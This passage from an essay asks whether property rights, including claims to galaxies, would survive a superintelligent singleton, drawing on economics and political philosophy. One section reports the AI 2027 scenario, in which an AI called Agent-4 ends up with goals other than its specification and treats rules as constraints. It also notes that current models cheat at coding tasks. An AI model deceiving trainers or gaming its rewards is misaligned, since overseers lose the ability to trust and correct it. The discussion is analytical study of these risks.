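In 2026 several writers argued over whether shares in AI companies might one day buy galaxies. Trammell and Patel made the economic case that they could. Capital and labour now depend on each other, so an extra hammer is not worth much if there are too few workers to use it. When the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise, which limits how much richer they can become than everyone else. Robots that could do all work would end this, because they would stay useful however many there were. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

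After that, patience would largely decide who got ahead. If two people have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the income, the saver will have nearly 99% of their combined wealth after 50 years. Trammell and Patel think the winners would also need to take the right amount of risk and restrict what they and their heirs could do later. In a note introducing his essay with Trammell, Patel described the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies". He meant this as a warning, and he saw no obvious solution.

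Trammell and Patel explain who would own most if the rules of property stayed in force, but they say less about why those rules would last. They do suggest that people could keep some political power after machines had taken their jobs, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. But nobody would be able to destroy enough to threaten a singleton. A singleton would also remove the main obstacle they see to heavy taxes on capital, that owners can move it to another country or into space. So even if it recognised every share, it could tax the owners as heavily as it liked.

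Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, thinks a future that belongs to a few rich people is possible but unlikely, and calls it a "tiny shoreline" between the ocean of total annihilation and a continent of plenty. Even there, he joked, the worst case would be owning a moon in a galaxy that belonged to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, which is another promise made before the singleton.

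### Would an AI carry existing law forward?

Alexander replied to Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* with an argument about how companies train AI. A company writes a specification, a document on how its models should behave (OpenAI publishes one), and trains them to follow it. Alexander agreed that if the training failed, nobody would own anything. If it succeeded, he thought there was a strong possibility that a superintelligence would follow its specification in the spirit the company intended.

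He expected the document to contain instructions like those one would give a good remote worker, such as serving users well, obeying national law and deferring to some kind of board. He thought companies would have little time to replace it between building an AI that could do an office job and building a superintelligence. The superintelligence would then start out instructed to obey the law, and money might keep its value. He had explained in his 2025 essay that he did not expect companies to let an AI act on its own moral judgement instead, because it is always in a company's interest to tell its AI to follow the company, and always in a government's interest to tell it to follow the government.

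Some critics doubted that training would make an AI obey the text. One pointed out that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests they have not really absorbed the rules. Another participant answered that training had rewarded this cheating, and that models otherwise mostly follow their specifications. Alexander conceded that no existing method works in every situation. But he said that if people survive, someone will have found a method that does, and he saw no reason it should not be a version of the current one.

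The critics could have cited *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped to write. According to a note in it, a company can train an AI on its specification but "can't check to see whether or not it worked". In the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 goes through such training and ends up with different aims. Outside a narrow range of subjects, its trainers could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest, so perfect honesty did not earn the highest scores. Agent-4 comes to treat most rules as constraints, the way a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations.

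Lermen objected that companies write these documents for chatbots. In its document, OpenAI tells its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and Lermen thought this contradicted the idea that they would uphold property rights. The two are compatible while people enforce the law, since an AI can obey the law without making anyone else obey it. But a superintelligence that became a singleton would be the enforcer, so somebody would have to change that instruction first.

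Other critics thought that insiders could change the text. One imagined a company that defined its specification as whatever document carried its digital signature at a certain web address. The chief executive could keep a copy of the signing key and replace the document at the last moment, and each step would look harmless by itself. Alexander's point that a chief executive would need the staff's help applies here too. It is weaker against another commenter's suggestion that a whole company might train its AI to favour the company over the rest of the world while publishing a different text, because the employees who would have to report the plan would also stand to gain from it.

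Even if Alexander is right about the training, the result might disappoint shareholders. An AI that obeys national law will obey a new law that taxes or cancels their shares. Current law also doesn't let anyone own a galaxy. A 2015 American statute lets companies keep what they mine from an asteroid but not claim the asteroid itself. Someone would have to write new rules before shareholders could use their shares to buy a galaxy, and whoever wrote them could decide whether to honor old shares.

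### Being rich and controlling the AIs

In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials ranks above the trillionaires and must approve every change to the AI's specification. Almost all government revenue comes from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them, so the investors' fortunes depend on how much the government lets them keep.

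Investors also have no part in dividing up space. An American superintelligence and a Chinese one, which is secretly disloyal to China, divide it by treaty. The American side is stronger, so its AI gets the property rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. Because neither trusts the other, they design a third AI whose overriding aim is to enforce the treaty, and both countries replace their computer chips with ones that can run only this AI. Anyone who later bought a galaxy would hold it under that treaty. A share certificate from 2026 would help a buyer only if the people or machines in charge accepted it as payment.

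According to the scenario, the committee would eventually have to hand control to elected bodies or use the AIs to end democracy, and either seems plausible. Some investors have little say even now. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the shares Anthropic plans to sell to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and the company warns in its filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

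### Signing property away

Lermen thinks a superintelligence could trick people into signing away their property in a legally binding form. An owner could then lose everything without anyone breaking the law. A singleton willing to seize property would not need to do this. The danger comes from a singleton that wants what people own but follows the letter of its rules, or from a clever AI that a singleton allows to trade with its subjects.

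Existing law lets people escape some bad bargains, for example by proving fraud or undue pressure. These defences need a judge who can recognise the trick, and a judge is unlikely to recognise one devised by a mind far more capable than any human. The farmer might hire an AI adviser of her own, if she could be sure it would serve her interests. A simpler safeguard is a rule that she cannot sell certain things. The trusts that Trammell and Patel describe could have this effect, since a tricked heir cannot sign away capital she does not control.

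A rule of this kind also gives power to whoever can make exceptions. In 1790 the United States Congress voided purchases of land from Native American nations unless they were made under a public federal treaty. The law protected the nations from private swindlers, but it left the federal government in control of every sale. Most of their land then passed to the United States through treaties, many of which they signed under pressure. A singleton that alone could approve land sales would have much the same power over the farmer.

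### Owning a shrinking share

Owners can also keep everything they have and still fall behind. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people who hope to live off their capital in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Most of the growth had come from new kinds of capital, which belonged mostly to newcomers.

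The farmer's field shows how this can happen. Cheap grain from the American prairies pushed down English farm rents after the 1870s, although nobody had taken any land from its owners. But families who owned land where London was expanding did very well, because the supply of land there was fixed.

Investors could protect themselves by owning a little of everything, including whatever ends up growing, but Millidge thinks this is hard to do. The fastest growth usually happens in new firms, which an index of existing firms leaves out, and founders who can grow without much outside money need not sell investors a stake. Trammell and Patel report that ordinary investors are increasingly shut out, because private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

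Even small losses to newcomers add up over many rounds of growth. Millidge imagines that existing owners lose 1% of the value to newcomers in each round, and that the newcomers then own part of the capital in the next. He thinks the real loss is much larger, with existing owners probably getting less than half of the new value. The table shows what fraction of the economy a group would still own if it began by owning all of it.

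| Part of its share the group keeps in each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost none | almost none |

A shrinking share does not have to make anyone poorer. If the economy doubles in each round and the group keeps 90% of its share each time, it is about 357 times richer after ten rounds, so dilution hardly threatens its members' access to food and medicine. Millidge expects people to live better than they do now even as their share shrinks. But the number of galaxies within reach does not double along with the economy. If a singleton auctioned them after ten rounds, the group could afford only about a third of them, though it could have bought them all at the start.

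Millidge disagrees with Trammell and Patel mainly about whether AIs will own things. Trammell and Patel expect future entrepreneurs to be machines that people own and pass on to their heirs, so new fortunes would go to the existing owners. Millidge expects independent AIs to build up their own capital. He adds that owners already have little control over managers, who know far more about the business, and that AI managers would widen the gap. People might lose practical control of the economy long before they lost their majority of the shares. A singleton could settle the legal question by deciding whether AIs may hold property, but a ban would not help owners understand what their machines were doing.

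A LessWrong commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* did not think a peaceful decline in humanity's share would necessarily be bad, and compared AIs that take over the future to human children. Whether or not that comparison holds, it is hard to see who has wronged the farmer if others just grow rich faster than she does. She would still have her title, and her neighbours would still have to keep off her land, though she might never be able to afford the field next door.

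## Autonomy under a power that could always interfere

Autonomy here means running one's own life by one's own decisions. A farmer could keep it even if her neighbours grew far richer than she did, as long as nobody else made her decisions for her. Property supports autonomy by giving the owner an area of life in which she needs nobody's permission. If the field is hers, she can plant barley because she feels like it, or plant nothing. A tenant whose landlord must approve each crop might grow the same barley every year, but only after asking. In Locke's *Second Treatise*, people are naturally free to dispose of their possessions "without asking leave" (§4), within the bounds of the law of nature.

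A singleton could overrule the farmer at any time. Philosophers disagree about whether that would cost her any freedom if it never did so.

### Interference and domination

On one account of freedom, the farmer is free to do something if nobody interferes with her doing it. Philip Pettit (2026), a philosopher at Princeton, defends a stricter account in *Domination and Subordination*. He counts it as interference to remove one of her options, attach a penalty to it, mislead her about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Someone dominates her if they have the power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

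The idea comes from ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master could do as he liked only because his master allowed it. Pettit's modern example is an employer who can fire a worker for speaking about the government. If the employer lets the worker speak freely at election time, Pettit says, the worker has latitude but not liberty. He thinks domination matters most when it affects choices people need to flourish, such as managing their own affairs, moving house, obtaining material resources and making contracts. A singleton could interfere with all of these choices.

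Someone can also interfere without dominating. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for the key that evening and she refuses, she is following his own instructions. On Pettit's view, a state whose citizens share control of it equally can tax the farmer without dominating her for much the same reason.

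Locke thought that merely trying to get someone into one's absolute power was an act of war (§17). He reasoned that nobody would want such power over him without his consent except to force him to act against his rights. He should therefore expect anyone who sought it to use him as they pleased, and to kill him when they felt like it. Likewise, Locke allowed a man to kill a thief who had not yet hurt him, because a thief who would take his liberty might take everything else (§18). By this reasoning, a company that set out to rule the world would be at war with everyone it meant to rule, however good its plans were.

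Locke was inferring what people who seek power intend to do with it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argued that humans tend to abuse power because evolution favoured those who did, and that other kinds of mind need not share the tendency. If this is right, Locke's inference would fail for some machines, but it would still apply to people who built a machine to rule through it. In any case, a right to resist would be useful only while the singleton was forming, because nobody could win a war against it afterwards.

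### An enforcer that nobody notices

Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could guarantee security, perform a few other minimal tasks of government, and leave everything else alone. Suppose the farmer lives under such a singleton for 60 years and it never interferes with her or her land. If freedom is the absence of interference, she has been about as free as anyone in history, since the singleton has also kept thieves away. On Pettit's account, unless she and the other inhabitants controlled the singleton, she has not been free in these choices, because every harvest depended on its willingness to leave her alone.

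Pettit thinks that someone who learns afterwards that they were in another's power was unfree the whole time, but only if the other party was aware of its power.

Pettit's critic Niko Kolodny is more concerned with subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit presents this view, both parties must be natural persons and must be aware of the difference in power. A machine would therefore subordinate no one, whether or not people noticed it. This is reassuring if the problem with power is having to defer to a superior, but less so if the problem is having to depend on one.

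| Situation | Freedom as non-interference | Freedom as non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| An unnoticed enforcer that nobody controls leaves the farmer alone | Free | Unfree |
| A republic that its citizens control equally makes her sell a strip of land for a road | Less free | Free |
| A dictator tells her what to plant | Unfree | Unfree |

### Whether probability is what counts

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that someone's power over us is enough to make us unfree. As Goldwater explains, they accept that whether a master will interfere with a slave is then a matter of probability and depends on the facts of the case. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subjugate the people nearby but prefers to keep to himself in a cave. He thinks the giant takes away none of their freedom, and he could say the same of Bostrom's unnoticed singleton. *Being Free, Feeling Free* sets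 out the related objection that if the mere possibility of interference made us unfree, nobody could ever be free, because rogue police officers, muggers or a dictator with nuclear bombs might interfere with any of us at any time.

Carter and Kramer can still explain why most slaves with mild masters are unfree, because they count combinations of actions as well as single ones. A slave who must flatter her master to be allowed out can insult him or go to market, but she can't do both. If a dictator would seize the fields of his critics, the farmer isn't free to both criticise him and keep her farm, even if she never criticises him. A singleton that didn't care what anyone said about it would leave her free to do both.

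Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that the two accounts may lead to equivalent judgements about how free people are. This might be because unchecked power and likely interference, though distinct, tend to occur together among human masters. They might not occur together under a singleton.

Pettit replies that if a low probability of interference were enough, slaves could free themselves by flattering their masters. He still gives probability a role. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) say that people need protection that would probably work if someone powerful wanted to interfere, however unlikely that is.

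Suppose an unchecked singleton has a one in 10,000 chance each year of wanting the farmer's field, and always takes the field if it wants it. In a world republic, some official wants the field one year in ten, but the courts stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Her yearly risk of losing the field is 0.01% under the singleton and 0.1% under the republic, so if only probability counts, she is freer under the singleton. Lovett and Pettit would ask what happens once someone wants the field. She then loses it every time under the singleton, but only one time in 100 under the republic.

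The one in 10,000 figure is much harder to check than the others, because people can count how often courts have stopped officials, but nobody has a record of how often superintelligences change their minds. So even someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer has a practical reason to want protection that would still work if the estimate were wrong.

### Whether anyone could escape domination

Simpson argues that Pettit's ideal is impossible to achieve. The state protects people from one another, and Pettit relies on the people to control the state by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. But a people strong enough to restrain a government could also overpower any individual.

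Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. All three are kind, so nobody interferes with him, but he still has reason to keep them happy. Simpson compares him to a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in India's caste system, drawing water from a shared village well. Villagers have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. If everyone in the village sincerely rejected caste, he could draw water without fear, but only the villagers' consciences would protect him. Simpson concludes that by Pettit's standards this man is still unfree, and so is everyone else who lives in society, including kings and generals.

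Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might join forces do not yet have the power they would have together. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening, where it would take two of her neighbours to overpower her, and any two could do it. To act together, each would have to know that the other wanted to attack her, and they would need an obvious way to do it. Most strangers lack this knowledge and would take a risk by asking. By contrast, white customers in an early twentieth-century café in the American South could throw out a Black customer without planning, because each knew the others would help. Lovett and Pettit say these customers dominated him whether or not they acted.

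This is a good answer where coordination is difficult, but it doesn't help the farmer under a singleton with a single mind, which needs no accomplices. A world republic would also be harder to control than an ordinary one. Lovett and Pettit rely on elections and courts for everyday control of the state, and on popular resistance if the government turns against democracy. If officials commanded robots that could put down any revolt, citizens would be left with elections and courts, which would protect them only as long as the officials respected them.

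Simpson thinks freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. If so, a singleton's good character could contribute to the farmer's freedom. Pettit would not count good character, but Simpson notes that Pettit does accept an internal check that disables someone, as a phobia can. Designers might try to build a similar incapacity into an AI, though this would require a rule that the AI could not remove.

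### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's 2001 book described a singleton that would let people do almost anything they liked with what was theirs. He called this superintelligence the Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks. It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and do what the inhabitants asked, unless they wanted to kill someone, use more than their share of resources, or upload someone's mind to a computer against their will.

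People who disliked interference might hardly notice the Sysop. It would let them use their own matter as they pleased and would step in only if, say, one of them began making a laser to fire at a neighbour's home. That person would get an "illegal operation" error, as computers once gave when a program tried something forbidden. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture was far too human, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

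Yudkowsky was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which vast numbers of minds live peacefully in independent computer cities. He doubted that the peace would last. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive city could conquer the others. Even if each city had only a 1% chance of being an aggressor, there would be a 63% chance that a group of 100 cities contained one. If defence is easier, nobody could stop a city's ruler from torturing trillions of captive minds, a danger Yudkowsky raised again in his 2008 debate with Hanson. A Sysop would prevent both the conquest and the torture.

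Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop offering everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an upload with an equal share of the Solar System. Because uploads could copy themselves in seconds, dividing everything equally again after each birth might make everyone poor. He suggested instead that creating a new citizen should require transferring enough computing power for it to live on.

In Pettit's terms, the Sysop would nearly eliminate domination by other individuals, because the farmer's neighbours could do nothing to her without her consent. But the Sysop would decide what counted as consent and harm, and nobody could overrule it. If the farmer burned the stubble on her field and the smoke drifted into a neighbour's house, the Sysop might treat this as an attack on him, even if she saw it as using her own land.

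Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI, not its programmers, should decide whether it would become a Sysop. He thought it should refuse if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power, but he expected it to choose to become one.

### Stable rules instead of constant help

*Free to Optimize*, a blog post Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, considers how even a benevolent AI could take away people's control over their lives. It begins with the principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had thought this principle reflected a misplaced respect for the past until he learned the usual reason for it. People can make contracts and plans only if they know how the courts will treat them. On this view, the law has to be predictable enough for people to improve their own lives, but it does not have to make the world perfect.

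Very powerful help can make people's own choices irrelevant. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000 and foresees that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. The gift is small, but the AI would have given him the whole million if it had foreseen that he would earn nothing. Another AI gives him $1,000,000 regardless of what he earns, and he keeps his earnings as well. The table extends the example to smaller earnings.

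| What he earns himself | Total if the AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives him a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is larger but leaves him more control, because every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. A singleton that quietly made up every shortfall in the farmer's harvest would likewise make her skill irrelevant. It would not stop her from doing anything, so her loss is not obviously a loss of freedom as non-interference. On Pettit's account, the singleton's power over her would be objectionable, but that power would be the same if it gave her no help.

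Yudkowsky also worried that people who trusted the help would stop trying, as some heirs to large fortunes do. He proposed giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, and otherwise leaving them alone. He pointed out that nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because people know that gravity has no exceptions, and they learn to use it. His later summary in *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the rules should be the same for everyone. He presented the proposal as a minimum standard for any alternative, and allowed that something better might exist.

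He thought modern legal systems did badly by this standard, because nobody can know all their regulations. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* worried that a singleton's rules might also be too complicated and need an intelligent mind to apply them. People can often predict what a judge will do because judges think much as they do, but they might not be able to predict a superintelligence in this way.

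### When the rule-maker can change the rules

A singleton's rules would differ from gravity because the singleton could change them. Suppose a river floods one strip of the farmer's field every spring, and a rule forbids her to plant another strip of the same size. She loses the same amount of land to each and can plan around both. The river cannot dominate her because it has no will, but the rule lasts only as long as the singleton wants it to. Predictable rules would therefore not make her free on Pettit's view, but on Carter and Kramer's view they would protect her freedom as long as the singleton was unlikely to change them.

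Fixed rules would still remove one thing Pettit dislikes about domination, which is that it gives people reason to flatter the powerful. Lovett and Pettit consider people sufficiently protected if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. If the singleton never made exceptions, the farmer would gain nothing by flattering it or its agents. But flattery might become useful again whenever the rules came up for revision, so frequent revisions would bring back much of the problem.

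The 20-year delay that would protect her title would also let her finish most of the plans she had begun. She would have a great deal of autonomy in how she farmed, but no say in the terms on which she farmed. A citizen of a democracy has at least a small say in such terms.

### Nowhere else to go

The worker in Pettit's example can usually resign, which limits what the employer can demand. Being able to leave a country limits its ruler in a similar way. If moving to the next country would cost the farmer £20,000, her ruler can take up to £20,000 more from her than the neighbouring ruler would before she is better off leaving. Under a singleton she would have no other ruler to move to, so this limit would disappear and the singleton could take everything she has.

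The loss of exit also makes it harder to say that people accept a government by staying. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume compared a poor man who cannot afford to emigrate to someone carried onto a ship in his sleep. The passenger does not consent to the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. Everyone born under a singleton would be in the passenger's position, because they could not move beyond its control.

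Yudkowsky's Sysop could not let anyone leave its reach, because they might set up a walled city and torture people there, but it could let them move between communities. Yudkowsky suggested that some communities might run their own virtual operating systems on top of the Sysop, and that Earth might become a refuge for people who wanted to remain human. The value of moving would depend on how many rules applied everywhere. The farmer could escape nearly every rule she disliked if the Sysop prohibited only killing, torture and the like, but moving would do her little good if it also decided how people everywhere used their land.

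### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give such systems authority. Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

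Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported him as saying AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report. Castro pointed out that Altman's position resembled the one Amodei said he held.

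The dispute was about social freedom, which concerns people's relations with one another, so "free will" is a misleading name for it. Pettit distinguishes social freedom from metaphysical free will in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. On Pettit's account, social freedom depends a lot on whether people can take a decision back after handing it over. A passenger who can tell a self-driving car to stop is in much the same position as the drinker who gave his friend the key.

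Being able to take decisions back might not be enough if people no longer understood them. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep the right to overrule their machines without knowing when they should use it.

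## Whether a benevolent singleton would keep private property

A benevolent singleton might see no point in letting its subjects own things. Hume thought property deserves respect only because it is useful, and a capable singleton might make it much less useful. Today, property keeps people from fighting over things, rewards them for working, lets them act on knowledge nobody else has, and gives each of them something of their own to control. A singleton might find other ways to do some of this.

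### Keeping people from fighting over things

Hume imagined that nature gave everyone all they could want without any work (§3.2). Nobody would then call a thing theirs, because anyone who lost it could pick up another just as good. He pointed out that people already leave air in common, and that where land is plentiful and water scarce, they may own the water but not the land. He then supposed that goods were as scarce as they are now, but that everyone cared about others as much as about themselves (§3.6). Nobody would then put up boundary stones between fields. He thought that families come close to this, and that religious enthusiasts had often tried holding their goods in common until selfishness returned.

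A superintelligent singleton could approach the first case for ordinary needs. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year. The second case fits less well, because Hume supposed that everyone was benevolent, and under a singleton only the ruler need be. The farmer and her neighbours would be more like children with kind parents. The singleton could stop their fights, but someone would still have to decide who uses what and when. The singleton might find it easiest to give each person some property, as many parents give each child some toys of their own.

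The singleton could prevent violence without private property. It would still need a rule for who used which field, but a queue, a lottery or permits might be enough. Even perfectly benevolent neighbours would need a rule to decide who uses a plough when each insists that the other take it.

### What would stay scarce

Some things would stay scarce however much the singleton produced. It could make a thousand fields like the farmer's, but only hers lies beside the church where her parents were married. Some people want the largest estate in the county, and the singleton could give that to only one of them.

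Matter and energy would also run short eventually. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach, assuming there are no other civilisations. The lower figure would give each of eight billion people about 125 million stars, but after 27 doublings of the population there would be less than one star each. That would take 2,700 years if people doubled their numbers once a century, but digital minds that copied themselves once a day would do it in less than a month, long before anyone had reached most of the stars.

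Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough wealth for it to live well, much like a rule Yudkowsky proposed for the Sysop. This rule works only if people have wealth of their own. Without private property, a singleton would have to ration the creation of new minds directly.

### Rewarding work and rewarding merit

Hume thought that people should keep whatever they make or improve, and be able to leave it to their children, because this encourages them to work (§3.28). If machines did all the work, people would not need this encouragement. Bostrom and colleagues allow that some human work would remain for customers who specifically want things made by people. A singleton that needed human work for this or any other reason could pay wages. Workers would have to own their wages, but they would not have to own the land or tools they used.

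A ruler with no need to encourage work might reward goodness instead. Hume thought that a rational creature who knew nothing of human nature would propose giving the most property to the most virtuous people, so that everyone's power to do good matched their wish to do it (§3.23). He accepted that this rule would suit a "perfect theocracy", in which an infinitely intelligent being decided each case separately, but he thought it would destroy society if humans applied it, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own.

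A superintelligent singleton would be more like this theocrat than any human government has been. It could know far more about people's conduct and motives, and people who felt undervalued could not start a civil war. But a complete record of the farmer's life would not settle whether patience counts for more than generosity. The rule would also lose much of its purpose, since it gives wealth to good people so that they can do good with it, and a benevolent singleton could do most of that good itself. And if the singleton reassigned fields whenever its opinion of someone changed, people would lose the predictable rules that let them plan.

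### Using what only the farmer knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason for leaving decisions to individuals that holds even if they are unselfish. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and it exists only in pieces scattered among many people. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and a farmer knows which corner of her field floods. Planners who work from statistics lose this knowledge, because statistics combine things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

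Hayek assumed that no central board could gather all this knowledge. A singleton with sensors in every field might gather it faster than the farmer could. Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution as the market. But he argued that even this mind would need something like prices, because it could not rework its whole plan whenever one thing changed. It would give each resource a number that reflected its importance to everything else, and use these numbers to adjust its plans. A singleton could do this within its own calculations, without anyone owning anything. Local decisions would not require private owners either. A singleton spread across several galaxies could not wait millions of years for instructions from the centre, but it could leave these decisions to its own local machines.

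People's wishes are harder to collect than facts about drainage. If the singleton asked who most wanted the field, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate, whereas a buyer has to give something up. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a benevolent superintelligence should do, Yudkowsky (2004) supposed that the superintelligence might have a complete readout of a person's brain. That would expose exaggeration but greatly reduce privacy, and there may be no definite wish to read. Arbital's later explanation of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion there is to let this person choose the toppings and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. A singleton could treat a farmer who wavers between barley and wheat in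 the same way. This is a good reason to let people decide things for themselves, but they could do so without private ownership of assets such as tin mines.

### Something of one's own to control

Control over one's own life is the benefit of property that a benevolent singleton would find hardest to replace. If it chose a farmer's crops for her, she might get better crops, but she would no longer make the choice herself. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The average amount of power is the same, so people who prefer the first option must value control of their own life more than control of anyone else's. Bostrom and colleagues take this as a reason to spread power widely, for example by guaranteeing everyone some inalienable rights.

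This supports a modest kind of property. To run her own life, the farmer needs a home, her belongings and perhaps the field, and she needs to keep others out of them. In Honoré's list of the features of ownership, these are the rights to possess, use and manage. She does not need the right to charge rent or leave the field to heirs, nor does she need many more fields. A right of use for life would be enough if the singleton could not easily cancel it. Some plans, such as building a cathedral, need much more, but people could pool their shares for those.

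### Whether to keep the old distribution

A singleton that kept private property would still have to decide who got what. Lermen sees no reason why a benevolent AI would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took power. He thinks it could just as easily reverse that distribution and leave nothing to the people who sped up AI development.

A benevolent singleton would have some reason to hesitate before abolishing private property, because people build their lives around what they own and what others have promised them. A farmer may have drained her field and planned her old age around it, and pensioners have stopped work because they expect their pensions. This is a much stronger reason to protect farms and pensions than to protect claims to galaxies, since nobody yet relies on owning a galaxy.

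Bostrom and colleagues also argue for continuity. They distinguish concentration, in which wealth becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which people's future wealth depends less on their present wealth. In an extreme permutation, everyone draws a name from an urn and takes over that person's holdings. Inequality stays the same, but nearly every household has to move. Bostrom and colleagues want enough continuity to avoid needless changes of either kind and to let people make bargains now about what they will share later. Owners who expect to lose everything also have a reason to fight the creation of a singleton. They could not fight it once it existed, so their opposition would protect them only if they had won a promise beforehand and the singleton kept it.

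Fairness is also a strong reason not to keep the old distribution of wealth unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk of building a superintelligence, so she should share the benefits. If everyone's wealth grew in proportion to what they already had, her family would get very little.

These aims conflict less if the singleton makes the world much richer. Suppose total wealth grows a hundredfold. The table shows what three people would have under different rules, in multiples of today's average wealth.

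| Rule | Person who owns nothing today | Person with average wealth today | Person with 1,000 times the average today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's wealth grows in proportion | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| People keep what they have and share the new wealth equally | 99 | 100 | 1,099 |
| Everyone gets an equal share of everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If people keep what they have, the poorest person still gets 99% of an equal share. This would satisfy the farmer, who wants to keep something she already owns. An investor in an AI company wants a claim on the new wealth, and would say the second rule confiscates it. Lermen's argument is strongest against the investor's claim.

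### Equal shares and auctions

Hume conceded that nature's gifts would keep everyone in comfort if people divided them equally and worked on them, and that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich (§3.25). But he thought that differences in skill and industry would soon upset the equality, and that suppressing them would make everyone poor (§3.26). He added that someone would have to watch for each new inequality and punish it, and that this much authority would turn into tyranny. He doubted that anyone could even hold such authority among equals, because magistrates' authority depends on differences of rank.

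Most of these objections are weaker against a superintelligent singleton. If machines did the work, holding back human industry would do little harm, and the singleton would not need to be richer than its subjects to rule them. But its monitoring would still be intrusive. If the farmer gave her nephew a tractor, the singleton would have to find out and take something from him. It could instead give everyone an equal start and then leave them alone, but those who saved would soon become richer than those who spent.

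Equal shares also don't settle who gets the one field beside the church. An auction would, and Yudkowsky has suggested selling the unclaimed universe to the highest bidder. But people can only bid what they have. Suppose an investor with a million pounds would pay £2,000 for the view over the field, while the farmer would give up almost anything to stay but has only £1,000. The investor would get the field. If each had 100 tokens to spend on everything they wanted, the farmer might bid 80 for the field and the investor 1.

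The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a fairer auction, in which shipwrecked people with equal numbers of clamshells bid for everything on an island until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. This gives everyone equal buying power and allows for different tastes, but on Earth it would make a farmer bid for her own home. A singleton that cared about settled expectations could auction the stars and exempt the places where people already live.

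### Asking what people would want

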